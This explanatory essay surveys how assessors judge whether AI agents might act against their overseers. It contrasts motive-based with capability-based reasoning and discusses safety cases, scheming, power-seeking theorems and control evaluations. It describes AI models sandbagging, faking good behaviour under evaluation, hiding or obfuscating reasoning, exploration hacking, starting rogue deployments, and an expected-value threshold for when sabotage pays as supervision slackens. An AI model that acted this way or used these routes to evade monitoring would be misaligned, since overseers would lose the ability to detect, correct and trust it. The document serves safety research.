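# Motive and capability in judging whether an AI would act against its overseers

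## The question and the three terms: motive, means and opportunity

AI developers now hand much of their work to agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. An agent's overseers are the people and systems entitled to monitor it, correct it or shut it down. One of the main questions in AI safety is whether an agent would act against its overseers, for example by sabotaging research or starting unapproved copies of itself. Some researchers try to find out what the agent is aiming at, while others try to find out what it could do without being caught. Both groups borrow their terms from criminal investigation, where detectives ask whether a suspect had the motive, the means and the opportunity to commit a crime.

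Suppose a software company uses a coding agent that can read the whole codebase, change most of it and start jobs on the company's servers. People review some of the agent's work, but far from all of it. The company asks two assessors whether to keep the agent running.

Two assessors can accept each other's findings about an AI agent and still give the company different advice. The first asks what the agent wants. She reads through months of its work, then sets up situations in which a little dishonesty would help it, such as a task it can't complete as specified, and finds that it is honest every time. She tells the company to keep it. The second looks only at what it could do. He goes through its permissions, finds that it can put changes into live systems before anyone reads them, and judges it skilled enough to make a harmful change look routine. He tells the company to cut its access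 today.

The assessors' positions can also be reversed. Suppose the agent cheats on tests whenever it can, but it is a mediocre programmer, it works in a sealed-off copy of the codebase, and a person reads every line it writes before the code leaves that copy. In this case the assessor who studies motive wants to remove the agent, while her colleague is content to leave it in place.

The broad access in the example is realistic. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *CEO Perspective*, a summary of the findings by the law firm Akerman, those agents worked with permissions and oversight comparable to a human employee's. Agents have also caused real harm. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026),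 given to a subcommittee, describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

For an AI system, motive refers to the goals or incentives that would lead it to act against its overseers. Using the term does not imply that the system has feelings. Means are the skills it would need to carry out a harmful act, and opportunity is the access, permissions and gaps in supervision that would let the act succeed. The colleague who went through the permissions was using capability-based reasoning, because he judged the threat from the system's means and opportunity without relying on a judgement of motive.

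### Motive in criminal law

Motive matters a great deal to detectives, even though it is officially almost irrelevant in criminal law. A Canadian murder case shows how both can be true.

The Supreme Court of Canada's judgment in *R. v. Lewis* (1979) set out principles on motive that Canadian courts still cite. A husband and wife had died when an electric kettle that came in the post exploded. Prosecutors charged the wife's father and a man named Lewis. They claimed that the father disliked the marriage and had hired Lewis to build the bomb and mail it. Lewis admitted mailing the kettle but denied knowing what was inside. The evidence was circumstantial, though a jury could infer from it that he stood to gain money. The jury convicted both men. Lewis appealed, arguing that the trial judge had neither defined motive nor told the jury what to do with it, and he lost.

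On those principles, motive is not part of the crime, and a prosecutor can win without proving any. Evidence of motive is always admissible, however, and in a circumstantial case it may matter a lot in deciding who did the act and whether they meant it. Proof that the accused had no motive counts in his favour. In Lewis's case, the disputed issue was whether he knew about the bomb. Evidence that he was paid would have made it more likely that he knew, but the prosecution did not have to prove payment.

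Intent differs from motive. Justice Dickson, who wrote the judgment, described intent as the exercise of free will to use particular means to produce a particular result, and motive as "that which precedes and induces the exercise of the will". A son who poisons his father for the inheritance intends the death, and his motive is the money.

Even judges confuse motive with intent. In *R. v. Hamilton* (2005), a man had emailed several hundred people offering, among other things, software that generated working credit card numbers. The trial judge acquitted him of counselling fraud, partly because his motivation was "monetary". The Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial on that count. Wanting a quick profit was his reason for encouraging fraud, and it did not show that he hadn't meant to encourage it. The judgment repeats an earlier case's example of a thief who steals a car to sell it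 and buy food for a food bank. He still intends to steal the car, even though his motive is charitable.

Rosenberg (2008) sets out the critics' complaint that the rule about motive is either false or vacuous, because it holds only if the distinction is defined so that motive never matters. Still, the car owner's position is a fair guide to that of the overseers. If an agent switches off a safety check, the check is off whether the agent wanted power or was only trying to finish a job on time. Motive matters to the overseers because it might help them predict what the agent will do next.

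### From a past act to a possible one

A detective starts from a harm that has already happened and uses motive, means and opportunity to narrow a list of suspects. Someone assessing an AI already knows the suspect, but no harm has happened yet, and hopefully none will.

This makes means and opportunity much wider questions. The detective asks whether this man could have built this bomb, but the assessor has no particular act to ask about. She has to list the possible acts herself, and any she leaves out go untested. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) count the completeness of that list among the assumptions behind capability testing, and they know of no agreed procedure for ensuring it. Ruling out motive is also harder, because it means proving that a model has no reason to do anything harmful in any situation it will ever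 meet, rather than that a man had no reason to kill two particular people.

The assessor has some advantages over a detective, who arrives after the crime. She can put the same model through the same situation a thousand times, and she can take away means or opportunity before anything goes wrong. But the model may have evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, and could then behave well until the test ends. It could also sandbag, meaning deliberately perform below its ability, to look less capable.

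Waiting for firmer evidence is a poor option. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that loss of control is fully observable only once it has happened, when restoring control may no longer be feasible. They take their own three factors from theories of crime.

### What testers measure

The idea of testing separately for what a model can do and what it tends to do goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper, written by 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of universities and institutes, proposed two families of tests. Dangerous capability evaluations would test whether a model could do certain harmful things, and the paper listed nine kinds of ability to look for, from hacking to long-range planning. Alignment evaluations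 would test whether the model had a propensity to put such abilities to harmful use. The paper is mostly a plan for work that was then just starting. It deliberately concentrates on models rather than the settings in which people use them, so it has no separate family of tests for opportunity.

Capability tests measure means. Testers give the model a task, help it as much as they can, and see whether it succeeds. Situational awareness, one of the nine abilities, is a skill like the others but fits awkwardly among them. It includes being able to tell training, testing and deployment apart, which a misaligned model would find most useful for spoiling tests of propensity.

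Propensity is how often a model behaves in a given way when it is able to, and it is the measurable stand-in for motive. Measuring it has lagged behind. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) puts this down to the lack of a proper formal model, and supplies one. In the usual model of ability, a subject of ability θ facing a task of difficulty *b* succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)),

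so the chance is a half when ability equals difficulty, and more ability always helps. Propensities don't work like that. A task may call for some caution, while too much caution leaves it undone. The propensity model therefore gives each task a lower and an upper limit, and a subject does best when its θ falls between them. The ability model comes out as a special case. In experiments, systems with similar abilities but different propensities performed differently, and in predictable ways.

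None of the four traits in those experiments was related to acting against overseers (one was a preference for red over blue). A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), provides material for testing more traits. It also describes using system prompts, the instructions given to a model before a task, to move the model up and down a scale from −3 to +3. If instructions can change the score, then a propensity is a property of a model under particular instructions, and a result from one deployment may not apply to another.

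Testers apparently cannot infer a model's propensity from its ability by assuming that smarter models behave better. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests of what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safety under pressure.

Propensity is only a stand-in for motive, because it measures how often an agent does something, while motive is supposed to explain why. An agent that deletes a log file in three runs out of a hundred has a 3% propensity to do so in that situation, whether it deleted the file to hide what it had done or to tidy up.

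Assessors establish the third term, opportunity, mainly by looking at the company to see what the agent can reach, who or what watches it, and how quickly anyone would step in. METR describes opportunity as whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned behaviour in agents, instead uses perceived opportunity, meaning a circumstance that offers an opening to exploit. The two can differ, since an agent may see an opening in a staged test where none exists, or fail to notice a real one for months.

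Opportunity also depends on the agent's skill. Spot checks by a busy engineer may be enough to supervise a clumsy model, but not one with strong covert capabilities, which are the abilities to reason, plan or act without its overseers noticing. This is partly why METR looked at all three terms together. It concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

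### Scheming and the arguments for safety

The hardest agent to assess would be one that behaves well because it is waiting for a chance to act against its overseers. Scheming means hiding misaligned goals, which the developer did not intend, from overseers in order to pursue them later. Balesni and colleagues require scheming to be strategic as well as covert, which excludes spur-of-the-moment lies. Earlier writers used the word only for a strategy that a model might follow during training, but Balesni and colleagues also apply it to models already in use.

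A developer who wants to show that scheming won't end in disaster can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, borrowed the idea from six British industries. For AI, they propose arguing that the probability of a catastrophe stays below some threshold, such as 0.1%. A safety case applies only to the setting it describes. If that setting includes a person reading every change an AI agent makes, the safety case no longer applies once the company stops the reading.

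A developer can argue that a system is safe because it would not try to cause the harm (an alignment argument) or because it could not cause the harm even if it tried (an inability argument). A developer can also concede that the system might try and could succeed without safeguards, and rely on the safeguards to prevent the harm. The evidence for this comes from a control-style evaluation, which tests whether the safeguards would hold against a model assumed to be hostile. The table summarizes what Balesni and colleagues say each approach needs.

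| Approach | Takes for granted | Must show |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment argument | The tests cover enough of the situations that might tempt the model, and nobody later modifies it in a way that makes scheming likelier | The model does not act on misaligned goals when it seems to have the chance, and is not just behaving for the test |
| Inability argument | The tests cover the abilities that matter and bring out close to the model's best performance | The model fails at scheming, or at causing the harm, with no safeguards in its way, and is not sandbagging |
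| Control-style evaluation | The model is hostile, the human testers are better than it is at finding weaknesses, and the safeguards stay in place after the test | The safeguards prevent the harm anyway |

The alignment argument is entirely about motive, while the control and inability arguments are meant to hold whatever the model's motives. The control argument depends on motive least. Clymer and colleagues have the developer assume that some models will follow the best strategy they have for causing a catastrophe. The inability argument still depends partly on motive, because a model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and a poor score proves inability only if the model was trying.

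Google DeepMind has published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to scheme. It holds that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm covertly, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team of six outside reviewers, credits the argument with avoiding the harder job of proving alignment, but challenges the premise about stealth. In 2024 one faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents that involved no stealth. They can't show how often a deliberate act would slip through, but they do show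 that very modest means can cause serious damage from a privileged enough position. DeepMind had measured the model's skills with some care but said little about where in Google the model would be working.

In 2024, Balesni and colleagues gave the alignment argument only a supporting role because they thought the science behind it was too immature for it to be the main argument. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability and then on control. They expected developers to rely on trustworthiness, their name for much the same argument as alignment, only as models became more powerful. If they are right, developers will come to depend on judgements of motive at about the time when a wrong judgement would do the most harm.

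## The case for judging by motive

A mediocre coding agent is safe enough when a person reads every line it writes, but neither condition is likely to last. Developers are trying to build better coding agents, and a company gains little from an agent if its staff have to read everything it produces. People who favor judging an AI by its motive therefore expect capable systems to have both the means and plenty of opportunity to do serious harm. They argue that the only protection at that point will be the systems' lack of any desire to cause it.

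The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered the alternatives in a 2021 report, which *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises. Developers could build only narrow systems, limit systems' abilities, or use them only in situations where they are known to behave. Carlsmith thought all of these would be hard to keep up. General systems are more useful than narrow ones, so developers have strong incentives to build them. Confining a system gets harder as it gets more able, because it has more options. Correcting it after release only works while people have at least comparable power.

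A system that doesn't want to cause harm will also refrain from harmful acts that an assessor forgot to list. Companies already rely on good motives in their employees. A bank has a vault and cameras, but it also depends on staff who would not empty the vault if the cameras failed.

The trouble is showing that an AI system is like those employees.

### Building an alignment safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was the first detailed attempt to show how a developer might do this. It describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own research, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then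 reset the datacentre. The developers worry that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

Training normally rewards good outputs, which fails once the human judge can't tell good outputs from bad ones. In debate, a proposed way round this, two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow it down to one disputed step, then to one step within that, until they reach a point small enough for a person to settle. Buhl and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence of who is better even though it follows only one of a vast number of possible sequences of moves.

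Their plan has four steps. The developer chooses a setting where a few mistakes can't do much damage, trains the agent through debate, obtains evidence that it held nothing back during training, and keeps training it while it is in use. The safety case then rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing how it plays.
2. Near that equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
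3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher figure, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim is hard to establish because nobody can check the agent's answers directly, which is why debate is needed. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary computation, too large to run, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on every branch. The developer would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this computation, and then argue separately that the computation's answers are mostly true.

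The fourth claim rests on a calculation. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, its error rate is 0.1%, and sabotaging a project would take 50 bad actions in the same run. The expected number of bad actions is 10, which is too few to sabotage the project. Buhl and colleagues can't tell which errors the judging will miss, so they assume that every error is as harmful as the agent could make it. The argument works only if ρ*k* is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most harm any one decision can do and *k* is the number of decisions before the next retraining. Where a single action could be disastrous, the fourth claim fails, and so does the third, because retraining would come too late.

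Buhl and colleagues acknowledge gaps in what they have proved. The largest is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a winning strategy during training so that training never reinforces it. Two debaters who avoided certain arguments could appear to have reached equilibrium when they hadn't. The paper lists several ideas for ruling this out, but none is known to work. Human judges may also share biases that a debater could learn to exploit.

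Another difficulty is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater could find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues hoped to address this with a new form of debate, in which one side breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. The method has since been published, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites it as providing mathematical conditions under which this kind of debate remains sound. Those conditions still have to hold for real research questions. If a slight change in the probabilities would reverse the answer, the method returns no answer. Overall, Buhl and colleagues judge that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

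Even a completed version would establish less about motive than its name suggests. Honesty in this safety case means giving correct answers, and an agent can give correct answers for many reasons. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater that has to reach the right verdict can still mislead by choosing which true claims to present and how to frame them. Much of the safety comes from the offline datacentre and the regular resets, which limit opportunity. Buhl and colleagues call it debatable whether their argument is about alignment or control, and suggest adding other evidence, such as tests for hidden goals. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI developers' approach to safety cases more broadly from a safety engineering perspective, and argues that a safety case should follow a system from development through deployment.

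### Why an AI might want power

Exploration hacking is a threat only if a model has a reason to hold back. The oldest argument that it would have one applies even if the model's goal is not sinister.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system might care only about calculating digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way, because those things help with almost any goal. He names five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent,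 improving technology, and gaining resources.

In one of Bostrom's paperclip examples, an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. Even after making them, it can never be certain that it counted correctly, so if it loses nothing by acquiring resources, it has a reason to keep acquiring them to check again. On this view, an assessor shouldn't be reassured to find that a coding agent wants only to finish its jobs, since the agent can't finish them if someone switches it off.

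Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, tried to prove something of this kind. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the total reward the agent can get from *s* by acting as well as possible, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. A powerful state is therefore one from which an agent could do well whatever its goal.

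One of their theorems states that if the futures open from one state include a copy of those open from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" means that if any set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles will favour the state with more options as the reverse. A second theorem extends this, under further conditions, to what the agent should do. Suppose an agent will spend the rest of time switched off, in room A or in room B. The three outcomes can be ranked in six orders, and being switched off comes top in only two of them, so the agent does better by staying on in the other four.

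The link between power and behaviour is looser than the paper's title suggests, and the paper includes counterexamples. In one small case, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first action is less likely to be the best choice.

Philosophers have since disputed the inference from these results to catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that are often conflated: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third and strongest claim, and in his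 view the theorems don't come close to establishing it.

Thorstad also doubts that counting shuffles is a guide to behaviour. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. Dreamland offers more futures than the rooms do, so by the theorem, most shuffles now favour going there. If agents really would go, the danger is easy to fix. If they would instead stay away because every state in Dreamland is much like being switched off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do. Thorstad compares the theorem to warning a man who helps old ladies across the road that most ways of shuffling his values would have him rob them, which is true but matters little because he was never likely to have those values.

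Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the defenders a good deal more. He supposes that a superintelligent agent gets its desires at random and asks what it would then choose. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave it more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or resources. Part of the reason is that wanting to have something is different from trying to get it. For example, Gallow would benefit from being a billionaire, but he isn't going to try to become one because it would take a lot of time and he would probably fail. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias towards keeping one's goals, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require it.

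*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the prediction that they will. It defines power as the range of outcomes, and of odds over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. Tarsney proves that if one option widens that range in every direction, practically any agent that maximises expected utility will take it. Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others, and he also proves that no measure of power could rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals would choose. An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the few outcomes it hates, while one that is hard to please wants a chance at the few it loves. The prediction is much more reliable for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would suit almost any goal. In a world of many strong rivals, where seizing power is risky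 and uses up resources, Tarsney thinks the prediction may not be very informative.

The critics seem right that "AI will take over" does not follow from "power is useful" by logic alone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are sympathetic to the worry, accept that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction, much as a state can seek power without obliterating its neighbours. But the overseers of a coding agent have a more modest concern, which is that it might disable a safety check that is slowing it down. An agent could do that without wanting to take over the world, and nothing in Thorstad or Gallow rules it out.

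### When acting against the overseers pays

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) gives the most useful account so far of what would lead an agent to act against its overseers or refrain from doing so, partly because it corrects Carlsmith's own earlier work. It focuses on attempts to take over the world but is also meant to cover smaller acts, such as interfering with shutdown or deceiving people.

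The question of whether an AI would act against its overseers arises only if the AI can make plans, act on them, stick to them, and consider plans that involve taking power. It must also care about what happens in the world over a long enough period for such a plan to work. For example, taking over the world would not help someone who wants coffee in five minutes, because it would take longer than that.

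After that the choice depends on five things:

- how satisfied the AI would be with its best harmless alternative;
- how much it values the result if its plan succeeds;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing;
- how likely it thinks success is;
- how much it dislikes the outcome if it tries and fails.

Carlsmith mainly argues that the classic argument for AI catastrophe could leave out most of this list by assuming an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many different ways. Such an AI needn't think about failure, and if it objects to lying, it can find a way to take over without lying. Under those assumptions, the slightest preference for power is enough to motivate a takeover. With a weaker AI, everything on the list matters. For example, an AI that wants only one paperclip, and already has it, might be put off by even a 1%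 chance that the attempt would end with the paperclip destroyed.

A little arithmetic makes the trade-off clearer. Let *S* be the value to the AI of acting against its overseers and succeeding, *F* the value of trying and failing, and *C* the value of complying. If *p* is the chance of success, the AI acts only when

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *C*,

which, as long as success is worth more than failure, means when *p* > (*C* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*). If success is worth 1, failure 0 and compliance 0.6, the AI acts only if its chance of success exceeds 0.6. If compliance is worth 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.9.

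| Situation | Success | Failure | Compliance | Acts if chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Compliance is more rewarding | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Failure is worse | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The AI dislikes what success requires | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| The AI prefers complying to succeeding | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | Never acts |

These numbers are invented, and real models may not weigh options in anything like this way. But the pattern is a problem for judging by motive alone, because the motive to act depends partly on opportunity. With an engineer reading all its work, the agent in the first row might have a 0.1 chance of getting away with sabotage, so it has no reason to try. If the engineer goes on holiday and the chance rises to 0.7, the agent now has a reason, although its goals haven't changed. Months of good behaviour under close supervision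 would have shown only that its chance of success was below its threshold, not whether that threshold was 0.2 or 0.9.

Bostrom gave a version of this warning in 2012. He wrote that an agent might cooperate because cooperation is the best way to get what it wants, but that its behaviour would change as soon as destroying humanity served its goal better.

The aim of judging by motive is to identify the kind of agent in the last row of the table, which prefers compliance to a successful act of sabotage. Such an agent has no threshold, so it doesn't matter how skilled it becomes or how carelessly people watch it. For all the other agents, the assessor needs to know about the supervision as well as the goals.

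### Changing the incentives

If an agent's choice depends on what compliance is worth to it, overseers could try to raise that value and worry less about its goals. Carlsmith mentions this possibility and adds that people may also have moral reasons to make compliance worth more to the agent.

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, make the boldest proposal of this sort in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They describe humans and misaligned AIs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. Their remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Small trades would then benefit both sides, and the prospect of many more would give both a reason not to attack. They don't think a bare right not to be mistreated would keep the peace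 in this way, since it wouldn't create ongoing gains from trade.

A narrower version would have a developer offer a deal to a particular model, such as payment or some later benefit in return for honest work or for admitting that its goals are misaligned. Either way, the overseers need to know only that the AI wants something they can provide, not everything it wants, and the AI has to believe that they will provide it. Securing that belief may be the harder part, because developers routinely put models through staged situations and a model can't easily tell a real offer from another test.

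Commenters on Carlsmith's post argued over the underlying idea. One argued that lawful routes to wealth make violent takeover a poor choice even for an AI that shares none of our values, because it could sell its labour and buy all the paperclips it wanted without the cost and risk of a war. Another replied that lawful conduct could still be dangerous, since AIs might legally lobby for permission to build factories whose waste heat boils the oceans. A third expected a misaligned AI to place almost no value on whatever humans could offer it. He also thought the AI would choose plans that looked harmless but gave it an advantage, and that people would have no good way to check the work it had promised to do.

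Rewarding an AI for complying can also make it more likely to act against its overseers, if the reward increases its power. Suppose an AI acts only if its chance of success is above 0.6, and its chance is 0.5, so it complies. Its overseers then grant it property and the right to trade, which raises the threshold to 0.9. If the AI can use its new wealth to raise its chance of success to 0.95, it will now act. Rewards that an AI can't convert into power avoid this problem, but they may also be the ones it values least.

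Still, these proposals might help with AIs of middling ability, which would be far from certain to succeed if they acted against their overseers. Carlsmith stresses that such systems could be very useful for alignment research and security before stronger ones arrive. An offer that keeps them cooperative for a few years could be very valuable even if it would never work on a superintelligence.

### Predicting motives from training

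None of this shows which goals an AI will actually have. Thorstad and Gallow reasonably object that arguments from random goals don't account for training by developers. Much of the work on motive has therefore turned to which goals training is likely to produce.

Thorstad collects examples of simple AI systems going wrong. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that modern language models would fail so crudely. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused with sensible moral reasons. That shows the model understood the objection, but it's weak evidence about motive,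 since a model with bad goals and some sense would have given the same answer.

The older accounts of how training might go wrong assumed much more capable systems. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises one by Richard Ngo, who sorts the goals that training might reinforce into three kinds: values that people want, such as honesty; tricks that work on human judges, such as sounding persuasive; and strategies that help with nearly any task, such as gaining information and resources. Overseers can train away the second and third kinds as long as they can spot them, but Ngo worries that a model which understands its own training will learn to hide them. In Ajeya Cotra's story about a model called Alex, Alex uses the same understanding to learn that looking well-behaved earns more reward than behaving well.

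Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) asked how likely this was, and one of its main arguments was based on counting possible goals. Many different long-term goals, such as making paperclips or computing digits of pi, would give a model a reason to behave well in training so that it could pursue them later. Far fewer goals would make a model behave well for the reasons its developers intended. If training selects more or less at random among goals that produce good behaviour, it will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith didn't think training was that random, and put the probability of scheming at roughly 25% for advanced models trained with the standard methods of the time.

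Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that machine learning doesn't work. A neural network can fit its training examples in a vast number of ways, and nearly all of them give nonsense on new examples. Yet trained networks usually handle new examples well, because training strongly favours some solutions over others. Carlsmith's 2024 post cites a similar point from Ben Garfinkel, that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that's no reason to expect a car not to work. The objection is sound against simple counting, but it leaves open whether training favours the goals developers want, and counting can't settle that question either way.

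Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offered a more careful method in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). For each motive a model might have, they ask what it would lead the model to do in training, and whether that behaviour would cause training to strengthen the motive. Suppose training rewards a coding agent whenever its code passes a set of tests. An agent that wants reward will do very well, as will a schemer that wants something else and seeks high reward to survive until it can get it, and an agent with a mix of habits that happen to produce passing code. An agent that wants to write good code, as the developers intended, will do slightly worse where the tests are flawed, because it won't exploit the flaws as the others will.

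Developers can act on this, since closing the holes removes the advantage. The method is limited, though, because training acts on behaviour and can't separate motives that produce the same behaviour. To choose between the reward-seeker and the schemer, an assessor has to rely on other considerations, such as which motive is simpler or closer to what the model had already learned from human writing.

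Training on a wide range of tasks, which developers do to make models more generally useful, could also strengthen reward-seeking. A trick that works on only one kind of task brings little reward when there are many kinds, while seeking reward helps with all of them. An agent that had learned to seek reward might have no long-term plans against its overseers, but it would have less reason to do honest work on jobs it expected no one to grade.

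## The case for judging by capability

An assessor who can't tell a reward-seeker from a schemer can still find out whether either one could do much damage. People who favour judging an AI by its capability think she should start there, because she can test what an agent can do and limit what it can access, but she may never learn what it wants.

Part of the case for judging by capability is that goals are hard to verify. Nobody can observe a goal directly, so assessors infer it from behaviour, and they can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose an agent would sabotage its work at one opportunity in 10,000. Testers who staged 1,000 opportunities would have less than a 10% chance of catching it even once, while an agent in wide use might soon meet 10,000 real ones. Balesni and colleagues give this as one reason why good behaviour in tests doesn't rule out scheming. An agent's goals may also change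 after the tests, for example if the developer trains it further.

Excess access is also easier to fix than bad goals. The company can remove an agent's excess access the same day the assessor finds it. It can retrain an agent that has bad goals, but then someone has to check the new goals, which is no easier than checking the old ones. Limits on access also work whatever the motive. An agent that can't change live systems can't do so to gain power or because a criminal has tricked it. Clymer and colleagues therefore want safeguards that hold against a system's users as well as against the system.

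### Capabilities and intentions in intelligence analysis

Governments have long faced the same choice when they assess foreign armies. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer put the problem into a formula:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent.

Singer multiplies intent by capability to estimate threat, so a neighbour with a huge army and no wish to attack poses no threat, and neither does a hostile neighbour with no army. Both must be estimated, and intent is usually harder to estimate. Planners can count tanks from the air, and a country needs years to build many more, but its government can change its mind in a week. Military planners therefore often advise preparing for what an adversary could do. In Singer's terms, they assume maximum intent, so the threat they estimate depends only on capability.

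Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines which signs of intent people used in British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. Political leaders relied heavily on their own beliefs and on personal impressions of foreign leaders. Intelligence agencies paid most attention to the adversary's military strength, but they used it to infer the adversary's intentions. The planners, by contrast, advise preparing for an attack without deciding whether anyone wants to make one.

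Inferring intentions from capabilities makes some sense for states, because a government chooses to pay for its army, but less for an AI, which didn't choose its abilities. *PropensityBench* found that general capability was largely unrelated to safety under pressure, which is another reason not to assume a capable model is hostile.

The military planners' advice also assumes that capabilities change more slowly than intentions, which is only partly true of AI agents. A model's skills stay fairly stable until someone retrains it or gives it better tools, but its access can expand within a minute if an engineer gives it a new password. A company that judges agents by capability therefore has to reassess them whenever their permissions change.

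### Three arguments that don't need good motives

Balesni and colleagues set out three ways to argue that an AI is safe without having to show that its goals are good. They apply them to a hypothetical agent that an AI company uses to produce training data for other models. The agent can do tasks that would take an engineer six to eight hours. It can run code and read the company's internal messages, and it works for long stretches without anyone watching. The company worries that the agent might corrupt the data and so introduce bad behaviour into the models trained on it.

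The most ambitious argument is scheming inability, which holds that the agent cannot scheme at all. It has three premises:

1. A model can cause this kind of catastrophe only if it is capable of scheming reasoning.
2. The model fails well-designed tests of scheming reasoning.
3. The tests brought out close to the best performance the model can give.

A model is capable of scheming reasoning if it can work out that someone with opposing goals has power over it, and that it should play along for now, weaken the oversight or change the overseers' goals, and can then do so. Balesni and colleagues grade this ability by how easily an overseer could notice the reasoning. Visible reasoning is plain in the model's written output, obfuscated reasoning is disguised there, and hidden reasoning doesn't appear there at all. A model capable only of visible reasoning may be safe if someone reads what it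 writes. In the example, the agent does well on most tests of visible reasoning and shows a basic ability to disguise it. People also won't always see its reasoning, so the company has to give up this argument.

The first premise is open to doubt, because even a model that can't scheme might be dangerous. A malicious person could train it to carry out a harmful plan that it would never have thought of on its own. The developer therefore also has to show that nobody has tampered with the training data, or that the model would be harmless or easy to catch even if someone had. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case challenged a similar premise by pointing to accidents that did enormous damage without any stealth.

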